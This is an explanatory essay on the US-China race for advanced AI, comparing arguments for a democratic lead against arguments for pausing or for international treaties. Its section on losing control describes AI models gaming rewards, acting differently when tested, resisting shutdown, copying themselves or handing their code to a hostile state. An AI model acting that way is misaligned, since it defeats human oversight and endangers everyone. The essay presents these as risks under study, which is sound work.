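| Access to American chips | Tighter controls frustrate smuggling and the use of data centres abroad | Chinese companies buy, smuggle or remotely use them |
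| Adoption | AI transforms major industries in the democracies | China puts slightly weaker models to use more effectively |
| World market | Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres are common, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies reduce Chinese access to their networks | Chinese military hackers get into more infrastructure worldwide |
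| Political influence | Washington has more leverage over Beijing, including on AI safety | Beijing has more influence over countries that rely on its AI |

To reach the better world, Anthropic wants the US government to close the gaps in its chip controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and promote exports of American AI.

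The bad scenario looks a lot like the present, with American models still only a few months ahead in 2028. The paper's main claim is therefore that a lead of a few months is too small. Its reason is much like Aschenbrenner's: companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

But Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a permanent victory for one side. It thinks China might gain an advantage with weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. A continuing contest seems more realistic than a single decisive moment, and it makes a lead in model capability less valuable than Aschenbrenner supposes.

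The two scenarios leave out other possibilities, such as an American president abusing a wide lead, or the United States and China agreeing on safety rules while their AI is about equally advanced. Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The Cold War offers some evidence against this, because the first treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

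### Altman's "democratic AI"

Sam Altman agrees with Amodei about the threat but puts more emphasis on building AI and spreading it. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, he predicted that authoritarian governments would keep the benefits of AI to themselves "to cement their own power", as Axios (2024) reported. If they took the lead, he wrote, they would also spy on their own citizens, build new cyberweapons and force foreign companies to share user data.

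According to Ma, Altman wanted a US-led coalition to protect its AI from theft, build many more data centres and power plants, set clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and create new bodies to agree on norms for AI. One of his models for such a body was ICANN, which manages internet domain names.

His claim that there is "no third option" besides democratic and authoritarian AI was the weakest part of the article. Rival governments might agree on shared limits, or a democratic government might use AI to entrench itself.

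By July 2026 Altman was proposing what looks a lot like a third option. In the *Financial Times* he called for a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give access to AI to countries and companies that "follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would also supervise AI laboratories, because commercial pressure can lead them into "unsafe racing". He modelled it partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957, during the US-Soviet arms race.

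A dictatorship could join a forum like that. OpenAI had already said in May that it would support a US-led body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). SiliconANGLE points out that enforcement would be difficult, because outsiders can't inspect a data centre as easily as an aircraft or a uranium plant.

Altman still talks about a struggle between "AI authoritarianism or liberty", but he now also sees a single company controlling AI as a danger, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). In a September statement on pacing, he said that no single country should gain outsized power either, the Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported. That position is hard to reconcile with a plan for one country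 and its allies to stay ahead of everyone else.

### Washington's version

The Trump administration wants the United States to win in AI but says less about democracy. Its AI Action Plan promotes exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data centres, models and applications. Amodei thinks treating AI mainly as a matter of trade is a mistake. He compares it to nuclear weapons, which no sensible government tries to sell as widely as possible.

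The two approaches lead to different choices of partner. Washington relaxed its limits on chip sales to the United Arab Emirates after the country supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (2026). The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies. Aschenbrenner warned against building AI data centres "in dictatorships that offer easy money". In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security policy Aschenbrenner expected.

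The US government can also be restrictive, but its restrictions often distinguish between Americans and foreigners. SiliconANGLE reported that a Commerce Department order limiting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. Anthropic restored Fable 5 within weeks.

The administration's policy on China has been mixed. It kept Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips off the Chinese market but moved to allow sales of the H200. By September 2026 it was also exploring a hotline with Beijing to prevent dangerous misunderstandings over AI, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026).

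Anthropic's language sometimes resembles the administration's. Chhabra's advice to the Senate was meant to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI", while Amodei's essay six months later described a partnership of sovereign democracies. The difference would matter to allies, because a coalition that served American dominance might cut off a democratic competitor and arm a useful autocrat.

### The companies' interest in the argument

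OpenAI and Anthropic profit from the case for a democratic lead. In 2025, OpenAI was offering foreign governments data centres and local versions of ChatGPT in the name of democratic values. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described expansion abroad as one key to making the company's enormous investments pay off. The three policies in Anthropic's *2028* would all help its business by leaving Chinese competitors with fewer chips, making its models harder to copy and helping American companies sell abroad.

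Altman and Amodei also differ in ways that suit their companies. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* notes that the friendly countries Altman wants to supply are also OpenAI's market, while Anthropic benefits when caution and being hard to copy count as advantages. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, a hostile opinion piece. Aschenbrenner has a financial stake too, because he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

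Critics have made this charge for years. The Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) said Altman's agenda that July amounted to asking the government for money and contained no concrete safety proposals. Amodei heard a version of the charge when his interviewer in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* told him that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing".

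Anthropic can reply that it turns down business. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier AI company to refuse service to firms anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions. It also wants outsiders to test the most powerful models, and the government to be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks. OpenAI now asks for mandatory national safety rules as well (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). These are real concessions, though refusing Chinese-owned customers also makes Anthropic's models harder for competitors to copy.

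The companies' financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Whether the Chinese Communist Party would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent doesn't depend on who owns shares in Anthropic. Nvidia has a financial interest on the other side, since it would earn more if it could sell its best chips to China.

The companies' interest is a good reason to want outside evidence for claims they are best placed to judge, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive. It matters most for the premise that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, because a leading laboratory that says so is partly predicting its own behaviour. Amodei says authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped. But Anthropic also says Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier partly by copying American models. If so, a stop by democratic countries would probably slow those laboratories too,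 because they would have fewer new models to copy.

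## The case that racing for the lead is the greater danger

People who oppose the race start from the idea that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters whether a laboratory in California or one in Beijing builds it. Most of them agree that a dictator with an obedient superintelligence would be terrible. But they think an AI that obeys nobody is more likely and at least as bad, and that racing further increases the chance of it.

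### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark attacked Amodei's entente strategy in October 2024, the month Amodei proposed it, in *The Hopium Wars*, the essay subtitled "the AGI Entente Delusion". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do essentially every mental task at least as well as a person. His argument has four steps:

1. If democracies rush to build AGI, China will almost certainly rush too.
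2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
3. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
4. So whoever gets there first will probably lose control of it, and everyone will suffer.

Tegmark calls the race to lead in advanced AI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third step. Tegmark thinks it has proved easier to build thinking machines than to understand and copy the human brain, just as it was easier to build an aeroplane than a mechanical bird. He complains that most "alignment" work, meant to give AI the goals its makers intend, only trains language models not to say bad things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also dismisses companies that claim to have a secret plan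 for controlling AI. He argues that a company has no reason to hide a working plan, because if it loses the race, it should want the winner to have one. But a company might have a partial plan that works only on its own models, or a plan that would reveal how it builds them.

Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could take over and merely predict that they will avoid it. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. He and Tegmark therefore disagree mainly about how large the danger is and how it compares with the danger of a dictatorship winning the race.

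### How people could lose control

Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour they like rather than writing its goals in line by line, and the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why this might go wrong. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training, so a developer may discover which goal a model has learned only when the model faces a new situation. Testing helps less than it used to, because frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

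An AI with the wrong goal could harm people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, more power and no risk of a shutdown. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants on land that an engineer wants to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. People might be unable to switch off a superintelligence once it had copied itself across the internet or persuaded them to leave it on. It might even send its code to a foreign government with little to lose, such as North Korea's, along with instructions and a promise of world domination. An AI that escaped from a democracy could therefore end up helping the dictatorship that the race was supposed to defeat.

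The evidence is suggestive but thin. Rendall and colleagues cite models that knowingly break rules to earn rewards, including in a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. Such cases show that training does not reliably produce obedience, but not that a model will seek power over people or that better training cannot fix the problem. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be very confident either that the danger was large or that it did not exist.

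### Three ways to lose

Losing control is one of three dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in a race. The most familiar is that the United States might start a race and then lose it, perhaps to a country that would otherwise have gone more slowly.

A race could also lead to war. Hurried militaries might hand more decisions to AI, possibly even some about nuclear weapons. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments might both expect to win a fight. A government that saw its rival about to pull decisively ahead might attack first. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a likely place for a war to start. Rendall and colleagues admit that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack over it but also less careful in building it.

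They think losing control is the gravest danger, because it could leave no winner. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. The plan depends on China not attacking while the United States pulls ahead, and then accepting American terms. It also depends on an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

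Both camps think a close race is dangerous. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to avoid one by getting far ahead, but his critics expect that the attempt would make China speed up its own AI development. If they are right, the United States would end up in the close race it was trying to avoid, with both sides more frightened than before.

### Less time at every stage

Racing could be a mistake even if its advocates are right about almost everything else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin by granting the advocates four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would let its owner dominate everyone else, it matters a great deal who owns it, and other countries are racing too.

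In a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer has a "safety range", the most capable AI it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the most capable AI it has built. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Tests can warn a developer that it is about to leave the range, but the warning is useless if the developer cannot stop. A developer that feels it must keep racing therefore gets little benefit from much of its safety research.

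Advocates of speed reply that researchers need powerful models to study, and may need AI to help solve the control problem, so slowing down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers get half as much time with each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. This is a good argument unless a race also brings in enough extra money and people to double the amount of safety work done each month.

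Solving alignment would still leave other problems. An obedient AI could still help someone seize power, or give a frightened rival a reason to attack. People might also hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer governed themselves. Preventing these things takes laws and agreements, and legislatures do not work faster when AI research speeds up.

A race can also weaken AI safety laws. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must drop safety rules to win. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to stay ahead of China, but it did not become law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the speed gained by dropping rules brings very little advantage, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems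 shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Test scores are a crude measure of a lead, but a lead of a few months would not justify giving up safety rules permanently.

Restraint by one country would achieve much less if its rival raced regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that anyone can be certain a rival will do so, and they do not say what a country should do if it is certain. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor its visible spending suggested a race to AGI. But in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to work towards superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. One company's plan is not government policy, but companies do most of the racing in the United States as well. A secret Chinese programme would also leave few public traces, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

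### The race as a game

Many people treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to show that this need not be true. In their model each of two states either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does, a figure they base on surveys of experts. Four situations can result:

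| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Both think losing control would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Each pauses if the other does, and races if the other races | The cost is high, but so is the fear of falling behind |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | One state is clearly ahead |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival outweighs fear of losing control, especially when the two are level |

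The mathematics gives the point at which a state would rather keep to a joint pause than break it:

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × L − 1

C is the harm from losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and r is the risk from racing. L is the state's chance of losing if both pause, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

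If the two states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, a pause holds when losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Anyone who fears extinction would put the ratio far higher. If one state instead has an 88% chance of winning, the leader would always keep to the pause, but the follower would do so only if losing control were at least 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. This result fits poorly with Anthropic's view that talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. However, the model leaves out threats and bargaining, which a strong leader could use to get the follower to pause.

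A simpler example with invented numbers shows why trust matters. If two states both hold back, each gains 3. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If they race evenly, each gains 0. Each state also loses 100 if control is lost, which has probability q if one state races and p if both do.

| The state | Its rival | Value to the state | If q = 2%, p = 4% | If q = 8%, p = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
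| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 10 − 100q | 8 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | −10 − 100q | −12 | −18 |
| Races | Races | −100p | −4 | −12 |

With the lower risks, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (8 instead of 3) or races (−4 instead of −12). In this prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore race and end up with −4 each, though each would have had 3 if both had held back.

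With the higher risks, a state whose rival holds back does better by holding back too (3 versus 2). If the rival races, the state still does better by racing (−12 versus −18). Restraint is therefore stable only if each state trusts the other to hold back, and it becomes stable in this way once q passes 7%. A state would do better to hold back even against a racer only if its joining the race added more than 10 percentage points to the risk.

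In the higher-risk case, a state should hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that its rival will. Inspections can lower that threshold by making cheating less rewarding and holding back less risky. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a secret racer early enough for the other state to draw level, the threshold would drop to 27%. Inspections could even lead states to hold back in the lower-risk case, where fear of losing control is not enough to make them do so. In that case, a state that expects its rival to hold back would do the same if inspectors had more than a 42% chance of catching it cheating.

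Leaders act on the risk they perceive, even if they are wrong about it. A government that believes the lower figures will race, and a rival that believes the higher ones will expect this and race too. Preventing a race would therefore require convincing both Washington and Beijing that the risk is high. Roussel and colleagues think worry about AI is growing. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and President Biden's order on AI safety that year. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The heads of several leading laboratories have since backed pacing, so worry has grown more clearly among the people building AI than in the White House.

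The example's result also depends on values, since it treats defeat by a rival as about as bad as victory is good. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as losing control would replace the loss of 10 with a loss of 100, and should then hold back in the higher-risk case only if 99% sure that the rival will too. Amodei and Tegmark could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about racing.

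### What they would do instead

Tegmark would go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps with particular jobs such as designing drugs or driving cars. He would let companies sell AGI only after they gave quantitative evidence that it was safe, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and then jointly press everyone else to follow.

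Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint research on safety. No country wants its rival to lose control of its AI, so each has a reason to share its solutions. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want cooperation, and are undecided about a proposal for states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

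The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition and begin as the only members of its governing council. Its main rules would be:

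- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 calculations. Training runs above a hundredth of that need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Members track every new AI chip from the factory onwards.
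- Members ban research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the rules.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about four times as many calculations as the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models and building specialised ones, but the halt might last for decades.

Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up the American lead, that governments could abuse the powers it gives them, and that the political will for it does not exist. They think the present course is more dangerous, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

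### A state that stays outside

North Korea is the obvious problem for any such agreement. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left and built nuclear weapons. The world has lived with that, but the draft agreement says that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If only the United States and China halted development, Scher and colleagues think someone else would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years.

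They answer that training frontier AI takes a great many chips, which the coalition could keep away from outsiders. The draft allows only members to own the chips or factories that could lead to superintelligence. If an outsider tried anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

Denying chips is the stronger part of this answer. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today, so North Korea would have to smuggle chips in or make do with the few it had. China is its neighbour and main trading partner, so Chinese help in stopping smuggling would matter a great deal. A halt led by the United States and China would commit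 China to giving that help, whereas the entente strategy treats China as the adversary.

Finding hidden chips is harder. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with 10,000 chips or more, but could not rule out well-hidden sites with up to 100,000.

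A determined government has several ways to hide an AI training site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres, or training spread over many small sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site big enough to train a frontier model. All of these methods would be difficult for a poor country under sanctions.

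Time works against the inspectors, however. As researchers find better methods, the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 100,000 H100s today. If that trend continued and a training run took just as long, the number would shrink quickly:

| Years from now | H100s needed |
|---|---|
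| 0 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 140 |
| 8 | 15 |

Satellites would start to miss such sites after just over two years, and after eight years the project would fit within the 16-chip limit. Faster chips would shorten these times, as would a single big discovery like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate, the transformer cut the calculations needed by a factor of seven.

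This is why the draft bans research as well as large training runs. If the research ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to 1.5, the eight years would become almost 22. Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could not interview researchers in Pyongyang, but North Korea would have fewer foreign discoveries to copy.

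Even a successful ban would only delay superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build it on widely available hardware. The same trend would undermine a democratic lead, since being ahead of China would not stop a small dictatorship from building a dangerous system on cheap chips. The leader might use its own superintelligence to police everyone else, but only if it had already learned to control it. Researchers would have perhaps decades to learn how under a ban, compared with perhaps a few years in a race.

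## The case against dividing the world into democracies and autocracies

Some critics agree with Amodei that powerful AI is coming, that somebody may manage to control it, and that it will give its owner enormous power. But they object to his judging which countries to fear largely by how they choose their rulers. They think this approach treats some dangerous governments as safe and excludes a country whose help everybody needs.

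### Authoritarian or aggressive?

The basic objection is that a government endangers other countries by being aggressive, not by repressing its own people, and it can do either without the other. Current Affairs makes this argument in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply from the American left to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei writes that the people most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression in China are the Chinese. Current Affairs agrees that such repression would be disturbing, but sees no reason for Americans to fear it unless China also threatens other countries.

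The magazine argues that ranking countries by aggression would put the United States well above China. It cites the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after 11 September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland by force. China's record is less clean than the magazine suggests. China took over Tibet in the early 1950s, invaded Vietnam in 1979 and has never ruled out force against Taiwan. But it has not launched a full-scale invasion since 1979, while the United States has launched several.

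The bigger flaw in the comparison is that, for most of that time, the United States could invade a distant country and China could not. A weaker state's good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would behave with the strongest army in the world, and this debate is about governments that AI might make stronger than any before them.

North Korea is both authoritarian and aggressive. Its agents kidnapped Japanese citizens in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2010 it shelled a South Korean island and, according to an international investigation whose findings it rejects, sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors. Replacing "authoritarian" with "aggressive" as the criterion would leave North Korea on the list of governments to keep away from powerful AI. The change would exclude Laos, which is authoritarian but which hardly anyone had proposed including, and might add the United States.

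Defenders of the division reply that repression at home and aggression abroad have a common cause, because a ruler whom nobody can stop from jailing critics can also start a war unchecked. Vladimir Putin consulted very few people before deciding to invade Ukraine in 2022, and Russians who publicly called it a war risked prison. Drones and spying software that can control a large population would also work against neighbouring countries. And a dictatorship that is peaceful today can change course whenever its leader does, though America's allies have found that an election can change a democracy's course in much the same way.

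This reply is weak because checks on power mostly protect people who can vote. Iraqis had no say when both houses of the US Congress voted by wide margins in October 2002 to authorise the invasion of their country. A court that would stop a president from jailing opponents may not stop the same president from bombing another country's capital. Political scientists have counted wars by regime type for decades, and those counts should carry more weight than the examples either side chooses.

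The magazine's distinction also doesn't resolve the concern about lock-in, which would be a disaster for the people living under the regime even if it harmed no one else. But Beijing has more reason to fear an AI lead meant to rescue those people than one meant only to keep Americans safe.

Current Affairs argues that Amodei ignores this effect, which scholars call the security dilemma. When one state acts to feel safer, its rivals feel less safe and respond in kind. The magazine also objects to the word "entente", which recalls the alliances that turned a local crisis into a world war in 1914.

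*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, raises a similar worry. It describes how the people who first proposed controlling computing power wanted to stop anybody from misusing AI, but came to focus on China as an "authoritarian" state around 2021 and 2022. Sweeping American chip controls followed in October 2022. The essay warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. It also quotes Amodei, who feared in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

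The Cairo Review understates the military side when it describes China's leading AI companies as civilian, with little or no connection to the army. That description may be true, but an army can use a model from a company that never meant to work for it, as Anthropic says China's army already does with DeepSeek's models.

The United States and China would be rivals even if no one called it a contest between democracy and autocracy, and China would dislike chip controls whatever reason the Americans gave for them. The label matters more for how the rivalry could end. The two governments can bargain over chips, but if the dispute is about China's political system, the Chinese Communist Party cannot settle it without giving up one-party rule.

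### The nuclear precedent

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) makes a more practical objection. He welcomes Amodei's call for governments to test and block dangerous models. But Amodei repeatedly compares AI with nuclear weapons and then proposes a closed group of friendly states, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections covered rivals as well as friends.

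Ryan gives two reasons why this matters. Verification requires inspecting the places where the danger is, and many of those will be in countries nobody trusts. Rules also need legitimacy, which they gain when the people who must obey them help write them. An engineered virus would spread beyond the coalition's borders. It might do most harm in poor countries with few spare hospital beds. Amodei's June essay mentions these countries only as recipients of benefits.

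The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to work towards disarmament. In return, the other members gave up the bomb and accepted inspectors, and they got help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined after agreeing to give up the Soviet warheads on their soil.

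Closed alliances also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could do without a bomb partly because the United States promised to defend them with its own, and American pressure helped end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. More adversaries also stayed outside the treaty than Ryan implies. China and France did not join until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which all built the bomb, never joined.

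The non-proliferation treaty could survive without China in 1970 because the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned nearly all the warheads, had written it together. The two countries that matter most in AI are the United States and China, so a system that starts without China resembles the treaty without the Soviet Union. The precedent therefore supports Ryan on the main point.

North Korea's case shows both the value and the limits of membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985 under Soviet pressure and let inspectors in in 1992. Within months, the inspectors found from samples that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1993 it announced that it would leave, then suspended the decision, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed after Washington accused it of secretly enriching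 uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal the next month. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day's, arguing that it had already served the other 89 days in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

If North Korea had never joined the treaty, no inspectors would have been there to take the samples. But the treaty could not stop it from leaving, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions for the withdrawal itself. Leaving an AI treaty could be even easier. North Korea needed a reactor and a reprocessing plant to turn its knowledge into bombs, whereas a member that left with a copy of a powerful model would need only enough chips to run it.

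AI would also be harder to inspect than plutonium, which leaves traces that a laboratory can date. Ryan admits that biology is the more discouraging precedent. Talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections for AI early, through the UN General Assembly, with the most vulnerable countries helping to set the standards for testing. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, a member from the 1970s, ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme in violation of it.

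### Beijing's version

The Chinese government rejects this division for its own reasons. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", and opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reports that the ministry repeated this objection in February 2025, after Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens.

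Much of China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is about development. Its 13 points call for more data centres, shared data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. They also call for respect for national sovereignty and for the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing digital technology. On safety, the plan calls for risk assessments, tests, research into how models work, and ways of tracing misuse. It proposes no limit on how powerful AI may become and no international inspections.

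A year later, China had an organisation to go with the plan. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the signatories, but also Brazil, which V-Dem counts as a democracy. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the launch and said AI could not be "governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

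In his speech the next day, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said AI must be "always under human control" and spoke of preventing a loss of control. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase that fits American chip controls. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years and promised to help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

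In September 2026, Amodei's call for a slowdown tested this position. The newsletter writer Alberto says the proposal has three stages: independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among laboratories in democracies, and eventually some international coordination including China. Amodei also wanted to keep the chip restrictions. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". To Beijing, the Americans were offering to slow down after making sure that China stayed behind.

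China had not refused to discuss safety, though. Later that month, Xi and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel between their governments, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

China is short of chips and would benefit from its own position. If no country may form exclusive groups or put up barriers, the United States would have to sell chips to it. But China has put up barriers too, answering the chip controls with export bans on critical minerals and rare earths, according to *The Cairo Review*. Critics suspect China of courting developing countries to dominate AI. On the day of the signing, a reporter from Chinese state television asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about that suspicion and about a claim in *The Economist* that China's open-source AI is a trap.

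Self-interest does not make the position wrong, but its respect for sovereignty is a problem because it leaves every government to judge its own conduct. Although the plan calls for privacy protection, no outside body would have the power to object if a state used AI to find and jail its critics.

Open-source AI also conflicts with the goal of tracing misuse, because nobody can trace what a downloaded model does on a private computer in Pyongyang. The Cairo Review's proposal has the same problem. It calls for the whole industry to publish its model weights so that neither side has to guess what the other has. That might reassure the United States and China, but it would also give North Korea the best models in the world.

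### A frontier laboratory for middle powers

Many governments worry about depending on the United States as well as on China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these countries build frontier models together. The 29 people behind the plan include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Oxford.

They call the members "bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. They name no members. Most of their examples are European, and they compare the computing power of the United States and China with that of the other G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan). The definition depends on capability, so the United Arab Emirates might qualify. But one aim of the partnership is to safeguard "democratic values", so the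 members might well repeat Amodei's division between democracies and autocracies among themselves.

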